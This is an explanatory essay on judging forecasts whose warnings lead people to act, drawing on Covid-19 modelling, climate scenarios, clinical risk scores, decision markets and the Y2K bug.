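On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, which estimated the effects of measures against Covid-19. They first modelled an epidemic to which nobody responded. According to CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19* (2020), they assumed that each early case would infect 2.4 other people. The virus would then infect 81% of the population of Great Britain and the United States, deaths would peak after about three months, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the US, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. Healthcare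 Purchasing News' headline, *COVID-19 predicted to infect 81% of U.S. population*, left out the condition that nobody responded, although the article reproduced the passage that contained it.

Britain went into lockdown a week later, so the no-action case did not occur there. By mid-2022 the UK had recorded about 200,000 Covid deaths and the US more than a million, but these totals can't show whether the forecast was right. Ferguson and colleagues had modelled a single wave lasting months, whereas the recorded deaths came over two years of restrictions, new variants and vaccines. Their forecast totals were for "the course of the epidemic", which doesn't give a clear end date for scoring.

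The objection about unprompted behaviour is stronger here than in the Ebola case, because people in rich countries could follow the epidemic hour by hour and many could work from home. Even in the simplest textbook model, modest caution makes a large difference. If each early case infects 2.4 others, about 88% of people eventually catch the disease. That falls to 73% if people permanently cut their contacts by a quarter, and to 31% if they halve them. Temporary caution would prevent fewer infections.

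Report 9 described the absence of both control measures and spontaneous changes in behaviour as unlikely. This no-action case showed the scale of the hazard, and Ferguson and colleagues used it as a reference for comparing policies, so defenders have a good answer to the charge that it was a false prediction. But the 510,000 figure doesn't help a minister choosing between a lockdown and voluntary advice, who needs to know what people would do if they received only the advice.

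The same problem affects later claims about lives saved. In June 2020, Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reported an estimate for 11 European countries up to 4 May. The researchers compared actual deaths with the deaths their model predicted without interventions. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) put the predicted deaths at 3.2 million and the deaths averted in the UK at 470,000. The researchers attributed an average 82% fall in the spread of the virus to the interventions. If people would have avoided one another anyway, that estimate overstates the effect of the official measures.

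Parts of Report 9 could be tested whatever the government did. Its figure of 510,000 deaths implies about one death per hundred infections, and researchers could check that rate against surveys of who had caught the virus. If Ferguson and colleagues had listed a few such quantities as evidence that could count against their forecast, critics could have argued about those instead of the death total for an uncontrolled epidemic that didn't happen.

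### Scoring scenarios for Covid-19

Later in the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected conditional forecasts on a large scale and then scored them. It asked several teams to project weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same four scenarios. The scenarios usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spread. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the hub published 14 rounds of projections, each covering three months to a year.

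Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, separated two reasons a projection could miss. The scenario might not match events, or the models might be wrong about what would follow from it. To check the scenarios, they looked at whether the true value of each factor fell between the two levels the hub had assumed. They could check 19 of the 28 factors used across 14 rounds, and the true value fell between the assumed levels for 14 of those 19.

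They could not check assumptions about measures such as distancing and masks. Data existed on official policy and people's movements, but they found no good source on compliance and effectiveness that was as specific as the scenarios. A judge most needs to check these assumptions when a warning prompts people to protect themselves. The engineer avoids this problem by making her forecast conditional on the council's vote, which is on public record, rather than on how carefully residents save water.

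To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues first removed every week after an unforeseen variant reached at least half of national infections, which excluded 79 of the 400 weeks. Such a variant took over in half of the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the one or two scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week to score. The hub's combined forecast averaged the teams' probabilities after dropping the extremes. Its ranges should have contained the true figure 95% of the time but did so only about 79% of the time, which is overconfident. A typical single model's ranges contained it only about 40% of the time.

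Howerton and colleagues also compared the hub with simpler alternatives, using a score that penalises both wide ranges and missed outcomes. The hub's error was 46% lower for cases, 39% lower for hospital admissions and 58% lower for deaths than the error of a model that assumed current levels would continue. Compared with ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, the hub's error was 48% higher for cases, 41% higher for admissions and about double for deaths. This second comparison puts the hub at a disadvantage, because the four-week forecasters usually had much more recent data. But the hub also had an advantage, because its best-matching scenarios were picked afterwards, while the ordinary forecasters had only one attempt.

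The matching was also imperfect. If it had worked and the models were sound, the selected scenarios should have scored best, but they did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues concluded that the hub was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. The hub also correctly identified only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when a warning matters most. It performed worst during the Delta wave of 2021, partly because people changed their behaviour when cases fell early that summer.

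Even so, the evaluation shows that judges can score large numbers of conditional forecasts if forecasters write the conditions down first. This approach left more than two-thirds of the projections unscored.

### When the no-action case is too unlikely

A forecaster can follow every step and still choose a baseline that isn't very informative. Climate scientists have argued for years over RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions that energy modellers published in 2011. It assumed no climate policy, and carbon dioxide emissions roughly tripled by 2100 as coal use grew fivefold. In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected about 4.3°C of warming under it by the end of the century. Many researchers called the scenario "business as usual", as though it were the likely result of doing nothing.

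Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that the scenario's developers chose it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without new climate policy. It was not designed to represent "business as usual", and other scenarios in that group had far lower emissions. Calling it "business as usual" therefore combined the condition that governments would not act with an extreme outcome under that condition. The water engineer would make the same mistake if she calculated what would happen without a cap in the driest tenth of springs and presented it to the council as what would happen without a cap in general.

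The 90th percentile also did not mean a 10% chance that emissions would go higher. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that the modellers who wrote the underlying scenarios did not design them to be equally likely.

Hausfather and Peters criticised the "business as usual" label for RCP8.5 in *Nature* in 2020 and argued that the outcome was becoming less plausible every year. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), and Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 as "neither problematic nor misleading" in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020). Some defenders argued that it still matched the total carbon dioxide emitted to date. Others valued it for exploring dangers that appear only at high temperatures, or because warming might release more carbon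 from nature than modellers had assumed. In its 2022 report, quoted in a University of Hamburg blog, the IPCC accepted that such scenarios are useful for studying high-end risks but said that nobody should present them as typical business-as-usual projections.

Both sides had a point, because they wanted the scenario for different purposes. An engineer testing a sea wall may want an extreme case even if it is unlikely, but someone estimating what climate policy has achieved needs a realistic baseline. Hausfather and colleagues put average warming in 2100 at about 3.5°C across published no-policy scenarios. Progress in policy and technology has lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C relative to that average, but the reduction would be about 1.7°C if measured against the highest-emissions scenario. They add that researchers can only estimate the path without action.

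The next set of climate scenarios drops the no-policy baseline. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) calls the old top emissions level implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. In the new high scenario, governments roll back existing policies. The medium scenario is the "current policy continued" baseline from the water example. It continues the policies officially in place in 2025 and leaves out pledges that no policy supports. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates about 3.3°C of warming by 2100 in the high scenario and 2.9°C in the medium one.

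President Donald Trump soon used the change to attack climate projections, writing in May 2026 that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) pointed out in *Factcheck* that RCP8.5 was a scenario, not a prediction, and that the IPCC neither created nor retired it. Judges can test climate models separately from the scenario by running them with the emissions that actually occurred.

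However, the scenario's own experts give different accounts of why it is now implausible. Detlef van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that it had never been a likely outcome. Chris Smith, who also worked on the new scenarios, said it was not implausible in 2010 but had become so because people reduced the growth in emissions. The two statements are compatible if the scenario had, say, a 5% chance in 2010 and has almost none now. If its chance was always close to zero, its disappearance is almost no evidence of what climate policy has achieved. Its developers gave no probability in 2011, so there is no forecast to check. Van Vuuren and colleagues have again declined to assign probabilities, because doing so requires judgements that researchers in the field do not widely share.

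## Scoring repeated forecasts when some warnings are acted on

A hospital may use one model to forecast the risks of thousands of similar patients a year, whereas a climate scenario describes one future for one planet. Doctors treat only some of the patients. An evaluator can use the outcomes of the untreated patients to score forecasts of the risk without treatment, provided she allows for how the doctors chose whom to treat.

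### Why a useful risk score seems to get worse

In an invented example, a model forecasts each patient's risk of a serious complication after surgery if the patient does not receive a preventive drug. It forecasts a risk of 80% for 100 patients and 10% for another 100. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the drug always works, and doctors give it mainly to the high-risk patients.

| Forecast risk | Patients | Treated | Untreated, with complication | Untreated, no complication |
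|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 9 | 81 |

Only 16 of the 100 high-risk patients have the complication, so the model seems to overstate their risk fivefold. Its average Brier score over all 200 patients is 0.313, but it would have been 0.125 if the doctors had treated nobody. Forecasting a 12.5% risk for every patient would score better, at 0.109.

Hospitals often judge such models by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the complication received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the AUC would be 0.85 if nobody received the drug, but it is 0.58 once the doctors act on the forecasts.

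Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. The more a model and the treatment it prompts improve patients' outcomes, the faster the model appears to degrade. They warned that refitting the model to recent data may not be the best response. If the hospital refitted its model to these 200 patients, the new forecasts would be 16% for the high-risk group and 9% for the low-risk group. Doctors who trusted these forecasts would see little reason to keep giving the drug to the high-risk patients, who need it most.

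The distortion can be large even if a model changes few decisions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy stayed constant while it prompted more and more treatment. When the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points, the observed share of alerts followed by the predicted harm was off by about 65%, and the observed share of harmed patients whom the model had flagged was off by about 40%.

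### Accurate models that do harm

A model can also keep scoring well while patients die because of it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit and continues it for those who don't.

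Suppose that with radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months, and the model forecasts these rates exactly. Suppose also that only 20% of the fast-growing group survive that long without radiotherapy. If the two groups are the same size, the new policy raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71 and improves the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.22, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. Both scores improve because the additional deaths make the outcomes easier to predict.

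Retraining can make this worse. In an illustration from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model gives a 9% chance of survival to a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose chance is at least 10%, so the patient dies. When the hospital retrains the model on newer records, deaths like this one seem to confirm the forecast and lower it for the next such patient.

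A calibration check would show that something had changed at the cancer centre, since 20% of the fast-growing group survived against a forecast of 40%. But a model also loses calibration when its use saves lives, as in the surgery example. For a simple setting with two kinds of patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it makes no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors treat everyone as before, or they change treatment only for patients whose outcomes the change doesn't affect. The self-consistent 39% flood forecast is compatible with this result because it is calibrated only after the town reacts.

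Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients with a trial that gives some randomly chosen doctors access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial measures the forecasts' value, in Murphy's sense, rather than their accuracy. A disappointing result could mean that the forecasts were wrong, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it could also mean that doctors did not trust them or had no effective treatment to offer.

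### Weighting the untreated patients

Scoring only the 110 untreated patients in the surgery example makes the model look more accurate than it is. Their average Brier score is 0.103, but the correct figure is 0.125. The complication is harder to predict in high-risk patients, whose average score is 0.16, than in low-risk patients, whose average is 0.09, and high-risk patients make up half of all patients but only 20 of the 110 untreated ones.

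Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving more weight to untreated patients of a kind that doctors usually treat. A high-risk patient had a 20% chance of going untreated, so each untreated one counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 patients. A low-risk patient had a 90% chance, so each counts as 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. The squared errors add up to 3.2 for the untreated high-risk patients and 8.1 for the untreated low-risk ones, and the weighted score is

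(3.2 ÷ 0.2 + 8.1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 200 = (16 + 9) ÷ 200 = 0.125.

The general formula is

score = (1/n) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)² ÷ uᵢ.

The sum covers only untreated cases, but n is the total number of cases. For each untreated case, q is the forecast, y is the outcome (1 or 0), and u is the chance that a case with the same recorded characteristics goes untreated. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) shows that this formula works in large samples even if the forecasting model is bad, as long as the judge estimates u correctly and three conditions hold.

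The records must include everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' risks. Suppose the doctors withheld the drug from the 20 high-risk patients who looked strongest, nobody wrote this down, and 10 of them had the complication instead of 16. The weighted score would then be 0.215, and the 80% forecast would look far too high, although it was right for the group as a whole. The judge can't check whether the records meet this condition, because they don't show what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug.

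Every kind of patient must also sometimes go untreated. Otherwise, u is zero for some kinds, and no untreated patients can represent them. Lastly, one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. A vaccine that stops people from infecting others breaks this condition, because it makes the unvaccinated safer than they would be if nobody were vaccinated.

Judges usually have to estimate u from past decisions, and a poor estimate can distort the score more than ignoring treatment does. In one of Boyer and colleagues' simulations, scoring everyone as if no one had been treated gave a Brier score 2.1% too low, while weighting with a faulty model of the doctors' decisions gave one 4.7% too high. They therefore also offer a "doubly robust" version, which combines the weights with a second model that predicts the outcomes of untreated patients. This version gives the right score in large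 samples if either model is correct, and its error in that simulation was 0.2%.

### What the correction changes in practice

The scoring method can affect which model a hospital adopts. In another simulation, Boyer and colleagues compared an ordinary model, fitted to everyone, with one designed to predict outcomes without treatment. Scored against what happened, the ordinary model looked better, with an average squared error of 2.9 compared with 5.5 for the other model. Scored against what would have happened without treatment, the ordinary model's error was 3.6 and the other's was 1.0. Weighting recovered both of these figures.

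Boyer and colleagues then applied the method to heart disease and strokes in 4,149 American adults, some of whom began taking cholesterol-lowering statins during the ten-year follow-up. The ordinary model had a Brier score of 0.069 when statin use was ignored. Three corrected estimates of its score for a population without statins were 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109, so ignoring statin use had made the model look considerably more accurate for that population than it was. The model designed for untreated risk scored slightly better than the ordinary model on all three corrected estimates, but slightly worse on the uncorrected score. However, the three corrected estimates should have roughly agreed. Because they didn't, the researchers concluded that at least one of the models used to calculate them was probably wrong.

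*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) found a sharper disagreement between scores in more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which families to investigate, and the models forecast whether someone would report the family again within six months if nobody investigated. One model was trained on all past calls and the other only on calls that led to no investigation. The first scored better on all calls, and the two scored equally well on calls that nobody investigated. A doubly robust score favoured the second model and showed that the first underestimated the risk, because it treated families the service had helped as though they had never been in danger.

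Scoring all calls also made the second model appear poorly calibrated by race. Black families were more likely to receive an intervention that reduced the risk, so forecasts of their risk without intervention looked too high. The doubly robust score showed that the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families.

Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues checked which calls had led social workers to place a child outside the home. These were presumably the most serious cases. If the hotline investigated the riskiest half of calls, it would catch just over half of these cases using the first model's ratings and 73% using the second's. This supports the corrected ranking if social workers are reasonably good at judging risk.

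Treatment can also begin partway through the period a forecast covers, as when a patient waits eight months for a liver transplant. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, count such a patient as untreated until the transplant, then drop her from the calculation and give more weight to similar patients who are still waiting. They used data on 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list between 2014 and 2019. Their models predicted that the average risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list within three years was 54.1% if patients never received a transplant and 11.7% if they received one immediately. After weighting, both averages were close to the observed rates. Compared with giving everyone the average risk, the forecasts lowered the Brier score by 67% for patients without a transplant but by only 12% for patients with one.

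Keogh and van Geloven also ran simulations in which they knew the right answer. Scoring only the patients who stayed untreated made a sound model look worse than giving everyone the average risk. It also made a model that overstated the risk look better than the average when it was worse. The weighted scores avoided both mistakes. When the simulations broke the conditions that weighting requires, the weighted scores became biased too, but they were still closer to the truth than the untreated-only scores in 58 of 64 comparisons. Someone unsure whether the conditions hold should therefore usually still prefer weighting to scoring the untreated alone, though weighting can go wrong, as it did with the faulty weights in Boyer and colleagues' simulation.

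### When a fixed rule decides who is treated

Many hospitals offer extra care to every patient whose risk score is above a threshold, which leaves no untreated patients above it to weight. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that offer extra care to every discharged patient who scores above 10 on the LACE index, a measure of the risk of returning to hospital. The second condition therefore fails for the patients whose forecasts matter most.

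The hospital could suspend the extra care for a while, but it would then have to find other work for the staff who provide it. A randomised trial keeps the amount of care the same and assigns it to patients at random. The untreated patients are then a fair sample, so an evaluator can score their forecasts without weights. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens wanted to use the treated patients as well, since trials are expensive and often small. They estimate what each treated patient's risk would have been without the care in two ways, one based on similar untreated patients and the other on how much the care reduces risk, and average the two estimates. In tests on artificial and real medical data, this method picked the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated group alone.

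Once doctors rely on a model, a trial can be hard to justify because, as Ansari and colleagues point out, withholding forecasts from randomly chosen patients may put those patients at risk. They propose instead estimating how much harm the extra treatment prevented and adding it to the harm that occurred. In the surgery example, the drug prevented 64 complications among the 80 high-risk patients who took it. If none of them would have received it without the model's alert, adding these 64 to the 16 complications that occurred gives 80 in 100, as the model forecast. This can work even if doctors now treat everyone the model flags, because the hospital can estimate the drug's effect from older records. But the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and the method so far covers only yes-or-no outcomes and models that influence doctors through a single alert.

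A fixed threshold allows a comparison between patients just above it and patients just below it, who have almost the same risk but receive different care. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this approach to models that hospitals keep updating, where one patient's outcome can change the model and so affect how doctors treat the next. The comparison measures the combined effect of the model and the treatment on patients near the threshold. If the threshold is 20%, it provides little evidence about whether a forecast of 80% was right.

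### Why honest forecasts need some chance of every action

Economists and computer scientists found the same requirement while working on incentives. Hudson's competition stops experts from gaining by understating how well the best plan would work, but his theorems assume that all the experts know the true probabilities. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a solution that does not need that assumption, in which the decision-maker chooses partly at random.

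*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The company pays each expert for how much they improve on the previous forecast. Before the last expert reports, the forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. She agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 under the example's scoring rule. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

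Now suppose the company picks the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time, and divides the expert's payment by the probability of picking that option. If she is honest, there is a 10% chance that the company picks solar and pays her ten times the usual amount, so she still expects about 0.22. If she lies about wind, she expects the same 0.22 from her solar forecast, but there is a 10% chance that the company picks wind and multiplies her penalty by ten, so her false wind forecast costs her 0.32 on average. She expects to lose about 0.10 overall, so she would earn more by being honest.

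This is the same calculation as weighting untreated patients. An option the company rarely picks counts for more when it is picked, just as an untreated high-risk patient stands in for four others who received the drug. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that some payment rule makes honesty each expert's best choice for the current forecast if and only if every available action has some chance of being chosen. Their proof applies to experts who care only about their expected payment for that forecast and have no preference among the actions. An expert who will forecast again may still gain by first misleading the others.

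The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that she expects to be worse. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that she can make this rare by giving the best-looking action most of the probability, and that the experts need only trust that every other action has some chance. But as that chance approaches zero, the amount she might owe grows without limit. If she picks the worse option one time in a thousand, she has to multiply the expert's payment by a thousand when it happens.

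The decision maker can avoid randomising if she needs only a recommended action, not an honest probability for each one. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that for many kinds of preferences, including a wish to maximise expected profit, she can pay a single expert so that the expert does best by recommending the right action. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead suggests scoring experts on something related to each action's consequences that she can observe whatever she decides. This depends on finding a good substitute for the outcome she cares about.

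### Why weighting fails for a single global danger

Weighting becomes unreliable well before everyone is treated. Suppose the doctors in the surgery example give the drug to 99 of the 100 high-risk patients. The one untreated patient then represents all 100. If that patient has the complication, the weighted Brier score is 0.065, and if not, it is 0.365. The score would average the correct 0.125 over many repetitions, but the hospital gets only one score, and either would be misleading. If the doctors treat all 100, the high-risk forecasts can't be scored this way.

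When every government acts on a global danger, there is no other world where nobody acted to use as a comparison. Governments would not agree to create a fair test by choosing at random whether to respond. Even if they did, and the random choice was to do nothing, they would learn the outcome of a single case, which can't show whether the probability of harm had been 20% or 80%. Dividing the world into countries provides more cases, but countries that share an atmosphere, or catch diseases from one another, also share the effects of each other's precautions. A country that did nothing might escape harm because its neighbours acted, so its experience would not show what would have happened if nobody had.

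## Checking a claim of prevention against those who did not prepare

When a danger comes only once, a judge has no set of similar cases to weight. But some countries, firms and schools usually prepare less than others, so she can check whether those that did little came to harm. The year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) suits this approach because everyone faced the same deadline but prepared to very different degrees. The date passed with little disruption, and people still disagree about whether repairs prevented a disaster.

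### The date fault and the forecasts

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*). They expected newer software to replace their programs long before 2000. A program using two-digit years calculates the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but as 0 − 60 = −60 in 2000. Other programs read 00 as 1900 and could treat a valid bank card as a century out of date. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) mentions a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as "88". Engineers also worried about embedded systems, the chips that control equipment such as lifts, production lines and safety shutdown systems.

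The warnings included claims of very different strength. The most modest was that individual systems would fail. Stronger claims were that failures would spread from system to system and interrupt power, water or transport across whole countries, or that the economy would slump. A judge has to assess these claims separately, since finding faults in a payroll program doesn't show that a recession was coming.

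Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, made the best-known forecast of a slump. In July 1998, he put the chance of a serious recession caused by Y2K at 70%, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause…* (1998). He thought the American economy could shrink by 5% over 12 to 24 months, starting in late 1999. Banks might cut off credit to borrowers whose computers seemed likely to fail, and computer failures might break supply chains. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, gave a forecast too vague for any outcome to count against it. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) quotes him as saying that he didn't know whether Y2K would be a bump in the road or trigger a major worldwide recession.

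Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending at about $100 billion and cited a journalist's estimate of $500 billion worldwide. Thomas gives a global range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor.

After the quiet New Year, John Koskinen, the White House's Y2K coordinator, said the work had prevented massive disruptions (National Communications System, 2000). He also said that if nobody had done more than they had by early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end" (quoted in Quiggin, 2005). In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but that most of the money was wasted.

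The Senate committee, Thomas and Quiggin were all judging their own earlier positions. The committee had pressed for more repairs, Thomas had led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had written in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems.

### How little a quiet New Year shows

Suppose a judge starts with even odds on whether Y2K would have caused widespread disruption if nobody had acted, and that the repairs had a 90% chance of averting any real danger. A quiet New Year then had a 90% chance if the danger was real and a 100% chance if it wasn't. Her belief in the danger should become

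(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%.

The quiet New Year is weak evidence for either side, like the dry spring after the council raised the levee. Quiggin points out that this problem shaped decisions before 2000. Managers who ordered a complete set of repairs could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while those who advised waiting had little to gain and risked blame or a lawsuit if a system failed.

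The judge needs evidence that would differ depending on who was right. She can check whether engineers found the fault in real systems, what happened where a repair was missed or went wrong, what happened to people who prepared little, and whether earlier dates that could trigger the same fault caused trouble.

### Tests on real systems

Engineers found and corrected thousands of date faults before 2000, often by setting a clock forward to see what happened. Thomas reports that when Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998 and the computers shut down the reactor. Britain's defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired, and about 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle cards expiring after 1999. Thomas took some of his examples from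 websites and newspapers, so a few may be exaggerated, but there are too many for the fault to have been a myth.

The evidence for embedded chips is much weaker. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the controllers that ran its machinery. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those (4%) had a date fault. According to the Senate committee, experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Testing in the last three months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower.

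Quiggin argued that chips would rarely fail because changing a battery can reset a device's date, so equipment that depended critically on the right date would already have been breaking down. Thomas cites British research in which about 5% of embedded systems, and more than half of the sophisticated ones, failed tests of whether they handled the year 2000 correctly. A device could presumably fail such a test by printing the wrong date and still do its job.

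The low failure rate matters because predictions of collapsing infrastructure relied heavily on chips failing. It is also hard to credit the repairs for this, since the rate came from testing chips rather than counting breakdowns after the repairs.

### Where repairs were missed or went wrong

The most serious known harm from a missed fault involved a hospital laboratory in Sheffield that used software to estimate the chance that a pregnant woman's baby had Down's syndrome. That chance rises with the mother's age, and from January 2000 the program calculated ages wrongly. Chozos's *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, which draws on the official inquiry, reports that the laboratory told 158 women at high risk that their risk was low. Two of them gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*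 (2001) also reported two abortions, but four births.

A nurse at another hospital noticed within two weeks that the laboratory was reporting too few high-risk results. When she reported that an older woman had been rated low risk, laboratory staff asked the colleague who had tested the software for Y2K and were assured that it was fine. A midwife elsewhere raised the same concern in the spring. The laboratory staff became suspicious only in May, when someone corrected a mother's date of birth and her calculated risk did not change. Once a programmer looked at the software, he found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes.

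The Sheffield case shows a weakness in "fix on failure", the cheaper policy Quiggin favoured, which was to wait for most systems to go wrong and then repair them. He made an exception for a few critical systems that must run continuously. The screening program was not one of these, since nobody needed its results within seconds. It kept running while producing believable wrong answers, and people took almost five months to accept that it had failed.

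At the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) on 4 January, Deputy Secretary John Hamre said that the department had repaired 2,101 critical systems for Y2K and that only one had failed significantly. For several hours, a ground station could not process data from reconnaissance satellites. Spokesman Kenneth Bacon later explained that engineers had been unwilling to switch the system off, so they had tested each section of the repair separately, and the sections turned out not to work together. The outage shows that repairs carried their own risks, but not what the date fault would have done if the engineers had left it alone. The low failure rate also followed a large repair effort. Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch* (2000) reported that the Pentagon had spent $3.6 billion fixing several thousand systems.

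Small businesses that skipped upgrades provide a cleaner comparison. Some shops had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software, and the same charge appeared more than once on their customers' accounts. A small trucking firm in Portland that skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. These examples come from the Senate committee's list of several hundred reported faults, which the committee could not verify individually. They suggest that upgrades prevented real but manageable problems.

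The list is incomplete. Companies had no reason to publicise their mistakes, and 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described some. So a judge should not treat a lack of reports as proof that small faults were rare. But under-reporting can't hide a national blackout, so it matters much less for the claim of widespread disruption.

### Countries and firms that did little

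Quiggin's strongest evidence comes from people who ignored the warnings. Observers generally considered Italy the least prepared of the rich countries. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November 1999, the British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries had also done little. Quiggin reports that few of these places had any problems, and none had serious ones.

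Places that did not prepare and still escaped harm can be strong evidence that the danger was not real. Suppose ten such places each had a 50% chance of serious disruption if the danger was real. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that all ten would escape was (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A judge who began with even odds that the danger was real should almost stop believing in it after seeing all ten escape.

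The calculation changes if something protected all ten places at once, such as a software company sending every customer the same fix. The table shows how much, assuming the places face independent 50% risks when there is no shared protection.

| What the judge sees | Chance of this if the danger was real | Her belief in the danger, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet outcome after everyone acted, with action 90% effective | 90% | 47% |
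| One unprepared place escapes | 50% | 33% |
| Ten unprepared, independent places escape | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten escape, with a 10% chance of shared protection | 10% | 9% |
| Ten escape, with a 40% chance of shared protection | 40% | 29% |
| Ten escape, but all were bound to share the same fate | 50% | 33% |

Even a 10% chance that the places shared some protection makes the judge's remaining belief about 90 times as large as it would be if the places were independent. If all ten were certain to have the same outcome, they provide no more evidence than one. For some dangers, such as ozone depletion, there are no unprepared places to check.

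Thomas argues that early starters on Y2K repairs also protected late starters. They had made suppliers correct their software and equipment, and had paid for the development of tools that found date faults automatically. Repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few pennies, which let latecomers catch up. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and pushed host countries to prepare, and that many countries did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999. Other countries set their computers' clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty. Hamre also said that many countries had shut systems down as a precaution.

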